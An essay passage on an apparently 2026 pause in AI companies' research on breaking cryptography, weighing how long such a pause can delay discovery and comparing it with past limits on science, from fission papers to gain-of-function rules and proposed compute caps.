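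Even the two companies seem to have doubts. Their statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

"There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. That is probably true, but the companies need only a delay, long enough for people to replace the weak systems. If each capable group would take T years on average to find a weakness, working independently and with the same chance of success each month, the average wait until one of n groups finds it is

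T ÷ n.

If T is two years, three groups would need eight months on average and 24 groups would need one month. Two companies separately found weaknesses within what seems to have been a short period, so T may be small for the best models. The number of groups will also grow as other developers catch up. Anthropic's ban on customers should slow that growth, but it can't affect a model that people download and run themselves.

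The length of the delay depends on how far behind other developers are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, guesses the gap is closer to twelve months.

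The announcement may shorten the delay. Flyorov had to infer a secret from missing papers, but anyone who read the news in December 2026 knew that weaknesses existed and that AI could find them. Grubbs says that by 7 December the *New York Times* had also named elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way to secure web connections, as an area of concern. Some disclosure was unavoidable, because people won't hurry to replace their systems without a reason. Still, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

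### What the limits that held had in common

| Limit | What marked the line | Who could see a breach | Who could do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | The paper's subject | Journal editors | Dozens of physicists | Mostly held during the war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Type of experiment, then containment | Colleagues and NIH | Perhaps hundreds of biologists | Held with few known breaches, then relaxed |
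| Human embryos, 1984 | 14 days | Licensing inspectors | Specialised laboratories | Held, under pressure since 2016 |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 and 2025 | Expected effect on a virus | NIH, for work it funded | Specialised laboratories | Work stopped, with disputes over coverage |
| Biological weapons, 1975 | Purpose | Nobody with a right to inspect | Any capable state | Soviet Union broke it secretly |
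| Cryptography papers, 1981 | The paper's subject | The NSA, if authors cooperated | Academics in many countries | Faded away |
| AI work on codebreaking, 2026 | Attacks on cryptography in use | The companies | A few companies, for now | Reported pause of about two months so far |

This table can't give a reliable success rate, because secret breaches are hard to count and historians miss work that people quietly gave up. The first error makes limits look more effective than they were, the second makes them look less effective, and the size of both is unknown. Without defectors and the Soviet collapse, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success. Governments also started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima,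 was never built. Such projects get less attention than the weapons that exist, and it is often unclear whether people gave them up out of caution or because they cost too much.

With that caution, the limits that held best drew a line that people could check without predicting where the research would lead. Somebody also controlled something scientists needed, such as a journal, a grant or a licence. A clear line was not enough, since the NSA could recognise a paper on cryptography as easily as an editor could recognise one on fission, yet the limits on cryptography held less well. Scientists also had to agree with a limit's purpose or lose little by complying.

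A limit on computing power does well on the first two conditions. Inspectors can count FLOP much as they can count days, and developers need chips from very few suppliers. It does badly on the third, because larger models are what frontier companies sell. The 14-day rule avoided that problem for decades by forbidding something nobody could yet do. A legislature could copy it by setting a limit somewhat above the largest training run so far, before anyone had spent billions preparing to cross it. Companies nearing the limit would presumably ask for a higher one, as embryologists did. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below what companies have already used, so it would stop work already under way, and the scientific precedents for that are mostly short pauses or wartime measures.

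Article VIII of the MIRI draft looks more like the gain-of-function rules. Officials would have to judge whether a method would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, so disputes like the one over the Boston mice seem likely. Frontier companies also don't depend on government grants, so officials would have to restrict access to chips or use criminal law to stop them.

The cryptography pause is the most encouraging recent precedent for people who want to restrict AI research. "So it turns out that we can regulate math," wrote Nate Soares, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The pause does suggest that a government can get a few companies to stop a line of mathematical research within weeks, apparently without a new law. But breaking codes is a tiny part of those companies' business, while improving AI is most of it. An attack on a known cipher is also much easier to recognise than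 an advance towards superintelligence. And the need for secrecy should shrink as people replace the weak systems, whereas nobody can issue a similar fix for a better training method.

Mowshowitz also points out that the companies are still training more capable models, which will be better at breaking encryption whether or not anyone trains them for it. A pause on one use of AI therefore gets harder to maintain as general ability rises. He expects this pause to gain between a few months and a year or two, and thinks a longer delay would require slowing AI development itself.
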